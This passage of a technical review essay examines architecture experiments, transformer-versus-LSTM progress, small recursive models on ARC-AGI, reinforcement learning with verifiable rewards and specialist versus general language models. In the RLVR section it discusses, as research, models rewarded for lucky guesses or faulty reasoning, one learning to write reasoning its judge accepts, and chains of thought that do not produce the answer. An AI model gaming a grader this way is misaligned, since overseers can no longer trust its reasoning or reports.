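Chance also makes architectures hard to compare. Academic groups often compare them using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Allen-Zhu's 2025 study found that at this scale, changing the random starting weights or the order of examples can change benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. A 2-point gain from a new design may therefore be due to chance.

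Allen-Zhu's own proposal, the Canon layer, shows how a real improvement can get lost in this noise. An ordinary transformer has to use attention even to find out what the previous token was. A Canon layer mixes in the three preceding tokens directly:

h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_{t−1} + w₂h_{t−2} + w₃h_{t−3}

Here h_t is the network's internal representation of the token at position t, and each component of h_t has its own learned weights w. In the artificial tasks, these layers at least doubled the length of the chains that transformers could follow. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, the layers' benefit was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

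The benefit became clear in the 2026 experiments, which used at least ten times as much text. Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers together with a reduced form of the usual position encoding. At every size, the worst transformer with these changes had a higher benchmark average than the best one without them. At 8 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, rose from 60.6% to 62.4%. The modified model needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. Canon layers increase the parameter count by less than 0.2%.

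One result hints that modifying the transformer can raise its performance ceiling as well as save tokens. When Allen-Zhu doubled the training text for the smallest transformer from one to two trillion tokens, its benchmark average stayed at 57.7%. The modified transformer scored 58.9% with one trillion tokens and 58.7% with two. If more text could close the gap, the ordinary model's score should have risen. However, the longer runs used different batch sizes and learning rates, and the benchmark scores may have levelled off before the models stopped learning.

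Canon layers also changed the ranking of the fixed-state models. Gated linear attention, one of the simplest designs, lets old memories fade and adds new ones. Gated DeltaNet first checks what its memory already contains for a given key and writes only the correction. In Allen-Zhu's improved versions of both, Gated DeltaNet had the higher benchmark average at every size. With Canon layers, the averages were within 0.3 points of each other, though Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. Most of Gated DeltaNet's advantage may therefore have come from better access to the last few tokens, which Canon layers also provide with a much simpler mechanism.

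### How much the transformer itself contributed

The largest architectural change in recent language modelling was the move from LSTMs to transformers after 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured its contribution with a function f(C), where a transformer needs only C/f(C) operations to match an LSTM that uses C.

They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. Suppose the loss above the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to C^(−p) for transformers and C^(−q) for LSTMs, with p greater than q. Setting the two losses equal shows that the saving grows as

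f(C) ∝ C^(1 − q/p)

If q were three quarters of p, for example, the saving would grow tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates grow in this way.

| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, a very weak model | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Typical compute in 2017 | 77 times |
| Typical compute in 2023 | 352 times |

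The figure for 2023 compares LSTMs with an early style of transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the innovations they considered together reduced the compute needed in 2023 by a factor of 3,360, relative to an LSTM. The better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the smaller changes together contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and by that measure the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain. The smaller changes overlapped, so their combined effect was smaller than their separate effects would suggest.

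The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the fitted curve predicts. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two changes that depend on scale (the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing) still accounted for most of the total.

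This method cannot detect a difference in ceilings, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that LSTMs and transformers approach the same limit. They subtracted the same minimum loss of 1.9 from both architectures' results before fitting their curves. Under that assumption, the LSTM only needs more compute to reach a given loss, although needing 352 times as much may differ little in practice from having a lower ceiling.

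The study also leaves out data, and earlier estimates of algorithmic progress may have credited gains from better data to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the measured software progress came from data quality. Patel and Han tested this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining seven training recipes with seven public text collections, all from 2019 to 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

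The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Patel and Han compare only transformer recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, so their comparison starts after the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. The factor of 3.7 for later improvements is also fairly close to the 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to smaller changes. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. They also think many design changes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their small runs could not measure.

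### Small recursive models on ARC-AGI

If a fixed number of layers limits what a network can compute, running the same layers repeatedly should help, even if the network doesn't write out intermediate steps. Two small models from 2025 took this approach on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

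The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters. Its developers based the design on the brain, with a fast module that takes several steps for each step of a slow module. An outer loop feeds the result back through both modules to refine the answer. The developers reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, beating the scores of some language models thousands of times its size, and they credited the architecture for this result.

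ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, found that HRM scored 32% on its hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It then tested the system's components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules, it came within about 5 points of HRM without special tuning. The outer loop mattered much more, since training the model to refine its answer over several rounds roughly doubled its score.

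Data also explained much of the result. HRM trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training set, the score on the public puzzles fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance therefore came from learning each test puzzle's rule from its own examples.

The Tiny Recursive Model supports ARC Prize's conclusion about the hierarchy. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. This network scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. On difficult sudokus, a four-layer version with fewer repetitions did worse than the two-layer one.

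These experiments give stronger evidence that repeated computation helps than that any particular arrangement of modules does. Whether the repetition counts as architecture depends partly on how architecture is defined. Repetition lets the network perform more steps in sequence, but it also changes the objective, since training scores the answer after every round of refinement.

### Counting in image generators

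When more data does not help, researchers sometimes conclude that the architecture must be at fault. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked why image generators draw the wrong number of objects. These models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits a text prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained three existing models, with 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on artificial pictures they had made with 1 to 50 objects.

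For the largest model, this training reduced the average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3 with 1,000 pictures, and to 4.5 with 500,000. No model produced the exact number more than 23% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better. Accuracy was low even on the training prompts, so overfitting was not the cause. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is "inherent to the diffusion architecture".

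They then found that the starting noise largely determines the layout. With the same noise, the model put objects in nearly the same places no matter how many the prompt asked for. So they marked the intended position of each object by changing the strength of the noise there, and trained the model on this input. Exact accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%, and from 3.8% to 75.0% for more than 30 objects.

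The network was the same before and after this change, so its architecture did not prevent it from drawing the right number of objects. But a program had already marked the right number of places, so the improvement does not show that the model learned to count. The model still had no way to turn a number in the prompt into a layout.

The training was also too limited to settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. They trained for at most 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each, or 640,000 pictures in total. That is little more than one pass through the largest dataset, so the experiment increased the variety of the pictures without increasing the amount of training. It also didn't train a different architecture on the same pictures. The results are good evidence that more pictures alone would not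 have helped under these conditions, but weak evidence for the explanation Zhao and colleagues prefer.

### Do different architectures converge?

James Betker claims that the dataset determines the behaviour of "pretty much every model with enough weights and training time" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Some of the evidence on architecture fits this claim well. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet and trained both on the same text in the same order, their loss curves became almost identical, down to the small rises and falls. The modern transformer recipes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the older ones. Patel and Han's results also suggest that, among transformers, the choice of data matters more than design details.

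But models trained on the same data can have similar averages and still differ greatly in particular skills. Pythia and Mamba trained on the same text, and Mamba predicted it slightly better but was far worse at looking up a phone number. The 8-billion-parameter models that scored 50% and 95% on birth years had the same training text, and their benchmark averages were within a point of each other. Models trained on the same data can also differ in overall strength, as with the Go networks that ended up about 1,200 Elo points apart after training on the same games.

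The condition of "enough weights" makes the claim hard to refute. A larger fixed-state model usually has a larger state, so for any length of string, some model is large enough to copy it. Likewise, a transformer with enough layers can follow any given number of swaps. Experiments on finite models therefore can't rule out convergence at some larger size. At the sizes researchers have tested, the claim holds better for a model's average predictions than for skills that depend on a few tokens in a long text. Betker based it on the typical output of generative models, where failures in those skills would be easy to miss.

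## Reinforcement learning on language models with checkable answers

In most of the experiments on language models so far, the models learned from text that people had written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model learn from its own attempts at problems, somewhat as self-play does for a Go program. Developers use it to turn base models into reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first large examples in 2024. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 became the first model with publicly available parameters to match it.

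Researchers agree that RLVR makes models much more accurate on a single attempt, but not on whether it also lets a model solve problems its base model could not, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally.

### How the training works

The model gets a problem and samples a group of answers to it, often 8 or 16. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most widely used algorithm, GRPO, then computes an advantage for each answer i:

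A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

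The program checks only the final answer. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a sound argument.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to training. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. With a 0.01% chance per attempt, that falls to 0.08%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that standard RLVR has no effective way to push past a model's limits, because the problems that most need new reasoning give no signal. It argues that something outside the reward, such as a well-chosen order of problems, has to make them learnable first. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards are scarcest when the subject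 or style of reasoning is new to the model. A beginner at Go doesn't have this difficulty in self-play, since one side wins every game.

However, a model can also learn to solve a problem by training on other problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, 64 attempts at each of 17,000 mathematics problems, then trained it on all of them. Accuracy rose even on the problems that the base model had failed 64 times, though more slowly than on the others. The base model might still have solved these problems with more attempts, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time.

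*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to expect some transfer of this kind. It argues that RLVR improves the model on sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model can then combine them into longer solutions that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 80%, the model solves the whole problem in 11% of attempts, without having learned any new steps.

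### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against RLVR as a source of new ability. They compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They reasoned that if training had taught a model to solve new problems, it should stay ahead of the base model at large k.

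For mathematics, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a specialised Qwen model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, to AIME, a difficult American competition. They also tested models on programming and on geometry problems with pictures. For these, they usually started from models that had already been fine-tuned, because RLVR on a pure base model had proved unstable. Each starting model and its RLVR-trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings.

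The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models improved faster as the number of attempts (k) grew, and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two RLVR models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also ended up behind. The programming and picture tests followed much the same pattern.

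The models solved mostly the same problems before and after RLVR. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the model before RLVR solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, only one of which the earlier model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the RLVR model's answers were to the base model. They were about as predictable as the answers the base model was most likely to write. This would be expected if RLVR had only shifted probability toward existing solutions, but the test covered just two problems.

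Their most controlled experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with several RLVR algorithms on the same 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before RLVR | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
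| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These results are milder than the paper's headline. A one-point difference is about eight problems, and three of the algorithms produced models that matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. The clear loss came with longer GRPO training. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to nearly 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose to 42.5% on the training problems, compared with 28.3% on the test problems, so the model had probably begun to memorise. Part of the loss in coverage (the share of problems solved given many attempts) may therefore come from repeating a small training set rather than from RLVR itself.

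Yue and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. RLVR makes a model's answers less varied, which could hurt it at large k. But when they raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it improved only slightly and still scored lower than the base model. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved the result at k = 128, but the base model still scored higher. They did not settle whether much larger runs would overtake the base model.

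### Competence or luck

Lucky guesses may have inflated some of these pass@k scores. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per AIME problem, and their two models solved 23 and 19 of the 30 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of them, or about 19 out of 30. Neither model guesses at random, but a lead of four problems is weak evidence when random guessing could solve about as many as one of the models did.

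Because of this risk, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the RLVR model each had 25 such problems. They found at least one answer with correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RLVR model's. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had correct reasoning for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for four of six.

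These checks depend on what counts as correct. In one example of a correct response that the paper prints, the base model calculates how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. It sets up the right equation but gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes happen to cancel out, so the model still arrives at the right answer, 73.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues tried to measure this systematically. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another group had trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times, and they inspected doubtful cases by hand.

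By ordinary pass@k, the base model overtook the RLVR model, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. On two easier test sets the difference was small. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point loss, the RLVR model showed no improvement even by the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues blame the mismatch between Minerva's physics questions and DAPO's training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

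They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with correct reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to 1.46 and −0.36. Training then favours correct reasoning on average, although some faulty attempts also earn a reward. If a habit from pretraining makes faulty reasoning the more successful kind, the signs reverse and training reinforces the fault.

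The proof covers the direction of the change on training problems. It does not cover problems for which the model never produces correct reasoning, since p is then zero, or how well the improvement carries over to new problems.

The judge is another weak point. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may only have become better at writing reasoning in which that particular judge finds no error. They also found that training stops correcting faulty reasoning before it is gone. After 400 steps of their own DAPO run, the model answered most training problems correctly almost every time, which left no signal to learn from. On the typical problem among these, only about 70% of its correct answers had correct reasoning.

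*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used two measures to examine whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. One measure cuts the reasoning short at different points and records how much the model's predicted answer changes. The other asks a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the reasoning affects the answer or that a second model can derive the answer from it. A chain of thought can therefore be free of errors without having produced the answer, which weakens CoT-Pass@K as evidence of better reasoning.

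Programming is a better test of coverage, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model caught up with DeepCoder-14B, an RLVR model. Wen and colleagues tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which had also started from a distilled DeepSeek model. It stayed ahead of its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A third model, Skywork-OR1, stayed ahead on the latest version, and its lead came entirely from the medium and hard problems. Guessing can't explain these leads, so they are probably the best evidence that RLVR can widen coverage. It is unclear why DeepCoder behaved differently, because the models differ in size, training data and recipe.

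### Where coverage widens

One possible explanation is the length of training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier runs had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration began. Their own run lasted roughly 2,100 steps, judging by how Khatri and colleagues compare it with their longer one. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged some loss of coverage. Longer training alone therefore does not settle the question, especially since coverage fell as training continued in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

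The difficulty of the task seems to matter more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports experiments from 2026 in which Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B trained for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, single-attempt scores rose and scores at 1,024 attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues had described, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the Qwen base model rarely solved, RLVR raised Qwen's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. Gemma also solved more BoxNet problems at 1,024 attempts, although its single-attempt score fell.

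The paper explains both outcomes as a shift in how often the model uses strategies it already has. A base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the necessary strategy ten times as common, that chance rises to over 99%, and if training makes it ten times as rare, the chance falls to 5%. In the paper's theory, the direction of the shift depends on whether the strategies that work on the training problems also suit the new one. Such shifts can greatly raise the score on a test set full of problems that the base model almost never solves. If the base model already solves nearly everything in 1,024 attempts, the score has more room to fall than to rise.

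The training data can also affect whether coverage rises or falls. Training Qwen on mathematics alone moved its coverage on a set of programming contests in one direction, while training it on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems moved it in the other.

To see how the reasoning had changed, the researchers sorted 16 answers from each Qwen model to each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster. These strategies may not be new to the model, since one that appears in 5% of the base model's answers would be missing from a sample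 of 16 about 44% of the time.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for gains instead on tasks where the model has to use a tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to look up the director and then search for that person. If it can search only once, more attempts won't help. They therefore measured pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of searching.

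Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating expert search records for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds when the search tool was available.

| Type of problem | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool, not in the training data | 84 | 89 | 84 |
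| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the reinforcement-learning model scored slightly lower than the original with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead kept growing up to 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary" on such tasks.

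The data don't support a claim that strong. The lead of four problems comes from five that only the trained model solved and one that only the original solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, each model solved three problems that the other missed, which suggests how much chance variation to expect. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine dependent-search problems that the imitator missed, and the imitator solved one that the reinforcement-learning model missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

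The mechanism Zhai and colleagues propose is also more modest than their conclusion. They think reinforcement learning shifted the model toward those of its existing search strategies that more often led to a right answer. The model seems to have improved mainly in how it used the text it found, since the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's search queries and lower probability to its reasoning. They say such a shift can widen coverage only if the original model already uses the useful strategies occasionally.

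### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation appears to widen coverage more reliably than RLVR. Yue and colleagues compared four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, an RLVR version and a distilled version trained to imitate long reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested. They conclude that it learned new ways of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

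The comparison did not hold the data fixed. The distilled model was trained on a large amount of text from a much stronger teacher model, while the RLVR model learned only from its own answers. The result therefore supports the view that data limits peak competence, in this case data from outside the model. But the teacher gained part of its skill through reinforcement learning, so the two methods are not really alternatives.

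In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B to imitate the answers that DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RLVR model, gave to the DAPO training problems. The imitating model matched the RLVR model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 and nearly matched its results with more attempts. Answers from later in the RLVR run were better training data than earlier ones, even when the judge found errors in them. These results suggest that much of what reinforcement learning contributes is a better set of examples, which the model finds by trying, and that the choice of objective matters less once those examples exist.

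However, imitation can also weaken abilities a model already has. In the search experiment, the model that imitated experts used about 15 different search sequences per problem, compared with 40 before training, and it lost the ability to solve seven of the dependent-search problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Gemma got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics after imitating solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Qwen3-14B, which is more similar to that teacher, declined less and did better than the RLVR versions on one science test. The paper's explanation is that imitation reinforces only the strategy in the example, whereas RLVR reinforces every strategy that leads to a right answer. Whether a student gains more than it loses seems to depend on how strong its teacher is and how similar the two already are.

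### What pretraining has to supply

All these results came from models that had already learned a great deal from text. AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, but Yue and colleagues explain that a language model could not, because there are so many possible token sequences that a random model would almost never write a correct solution and earn a reward. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough for RLVR to begin.

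They argue that the same pretraining then confines the model to answers like those the base model would write. A very different answer is usually nonsense, so it gets no reward, and training pushes the model back toward familiar answers. If this is right, better exploration could help, and so could tasks in which the model gets feedback and revises its work over several turns.

Wen and colleagues' theory assumes that, after pretraining, a model's correct reasoning already leads to correct answers more often than its faulty reasoning does. In the 2025 version of their paper, they use this assumption to explain why DeepSeek's pure reinforcement-learning method worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model while distillation worked well. They think the smaller model produced too little correct reasoning, and reached too many right answers without it, for the reward to train it well. This explanation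 fits their formula, but they did not test it by varying what the model learned in pretraining.

The evidence therefore suggests that the base model must already have at least a trace of a skill, though that trace can be very weak. Qwen's base model solved BoxNet problems in under 4% of attempts, and some of the problems that improved in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had produced no success in 64 attempts. None of these studies can show that a base model's chance of success was truly zero, since no finite number of failures would prove that.

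### Where training levels off

The other kind of ceiling, besides coverage, is the level at which a model's average success rate stops rising as RLVR continues. Khatri and colleagues estimated this level with their S-shaped curves. The table shows which changes to the training recipe moved it and which mainly saved compute.

| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Loss function | Much higher final level with GSPO or CISPO than with DAPO |
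| Numerical precision of the last layer | Final level up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Number of answers per training batch | Can shift the final level |
| Generating answers continuously, without waiting for each update | Similar final level, reached with much less compute |
| Way of normalising the advantages | Little difference |
| Order of the problems, penalty for long answers | Mainly speed |

The loss function matters because the model keeps changing while it trains. The answers in a batch come from a slightly older copy of the model, so the loss weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy that wrote it. With DAPO, the model stops learning from a token once this ratio has moved too far in the direction the update favours. CISPO caps the weight, but the model keeps learning from the token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer.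 All three methods use the same rewards and problems, so the model's final level of competence depends on more than the data and the goal of training.

Khatri and colleagues also fitted a curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Such forecasts are less dependable elsewhere. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that their accuracy varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

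*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that model size had the greatest effect. A much larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then pass the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was also pretrained differently, so this comparison does not show whether its size or its pretraining data improved its performance.

These curves track the average success rate, so a higher final level does not imply wider coverage. In the controlled experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 69.1% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the best RLVR model solved 28.3% with a single attempt. Better training could more than double that single-attempt score without solving any problem that the base model had not. A change such as a better order of problems could also make a few unsolved problems solvable while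 barely changing the fitted curve.

The gap of about 40 points suggests that, for models of this size, RLVR stalls well short of what the base model can do. Most public studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because larger runs are expensive. DeepSeek's early R1-Zero run used 100,000 processor-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. None of the coverage studies tested training on that scale.

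## Specialist language models against general ones

Most of the experiments with checkable answers trained a model on a single field, usually mathematics, and tested it mainly in that field. They did not show whether concentrating on one field is a good way to reach a high level in it. A developer who wants the best model for medicine or finance can train it mostly on that field's text, or start from a model trained on text from many fields.

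### What specialising could gain and lose

The case for specialising starts from limited capacity. A network has a fixed number of parameters, and whatever it uses to store football results is unavailable for pharmacology. Its training budget is limited too. If a developer can afford 200 billion tokens and 1% of ordinary web text concerns chemistry, a general model reads 2 billion tokens of chemistry, while a specialist could in principle read a hundred times as many. Small models should then gain the most from specialising, since a large one has room for both subjects. (The no-free-lunch argument, which comes up later with unfamiliar games, reaches a similar conclusion from theory.)

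However, few fields have 200 billion tokens of text. A specialist model with 300 million tokens must train on them repeatedly, and by the repetition formula from the experiments on fixed collections, even endless repetition is worth no more than about 4.8 billion fresh tokens. General text can fill the rest of the training budget, and some of what the model learns from it transfers. For example, a model needs grammar and arithmetic to make sense of a company's accounts, and it can learn both from text on other subjects. In the same experiments, adding Python code to a limited supply of ordinary text improved results even on tests that contained no code.

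Narrow training can also make a model worse at the skill it was meant to improve. The chess network trained on puzzles got better at puzzles but lost 258 rating points in actual games.

The remaining advantage of general models is commercial. They have many more users, so their developers can spend far more on compute. This advantage is separate from the effects of specialising, but it has decided many of the best-known comparisons.

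### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50.6 billion parameters, on 569 billion tokens of financial and general text. The paper *BloombergGPT* (2023) tests whether high-quality financial text improves results on financial tasks. Training the model took three times as much compute as GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, and a little over half as much as GPT-3.

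Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported tests of GPT-4 on the same public tasks. It also listed the results of small models that other researchers had each trained for a single task. The table gives accuracy for the last task and F1 for the others. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

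| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular company or topic | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of numerical questions about reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

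GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT, the financial specialist, on every task except finding names. That test had only 98 samples, and GPT-NeoX, a general model, scored 61.0 on it, so BloombergGPT's small lead there probably owes little to its training on financial text. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. They also think its training had made it better at reasoning, particularly with numbers. On a related set of numerical questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 69% to 78% when it wrote out its reasoning, though human experts scored 91%.

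The most likely explanation is that financial text helped a model of BloombergGPT's size but that GPT-4's other advantages outweighed it. OPT, a general model with 66 billion parameters, is closer to BloombergGPT in size. BloombergGPT beat it on all five tasks, by 23 points on sentiment toward a company or topic and by 15 on numerical questions. Some of that gap may have other causes, because OPT also differed in its general data and training. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, and the data may well have included a great deal of financial text.

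Parts of the field still cite the older result rather than the newer one. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) says that BloombergGPT "proved that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks". BloombergGPT outperformed the general models Bloomberg compared it with, but those did not include GPT-4.

### Medical models and their base models

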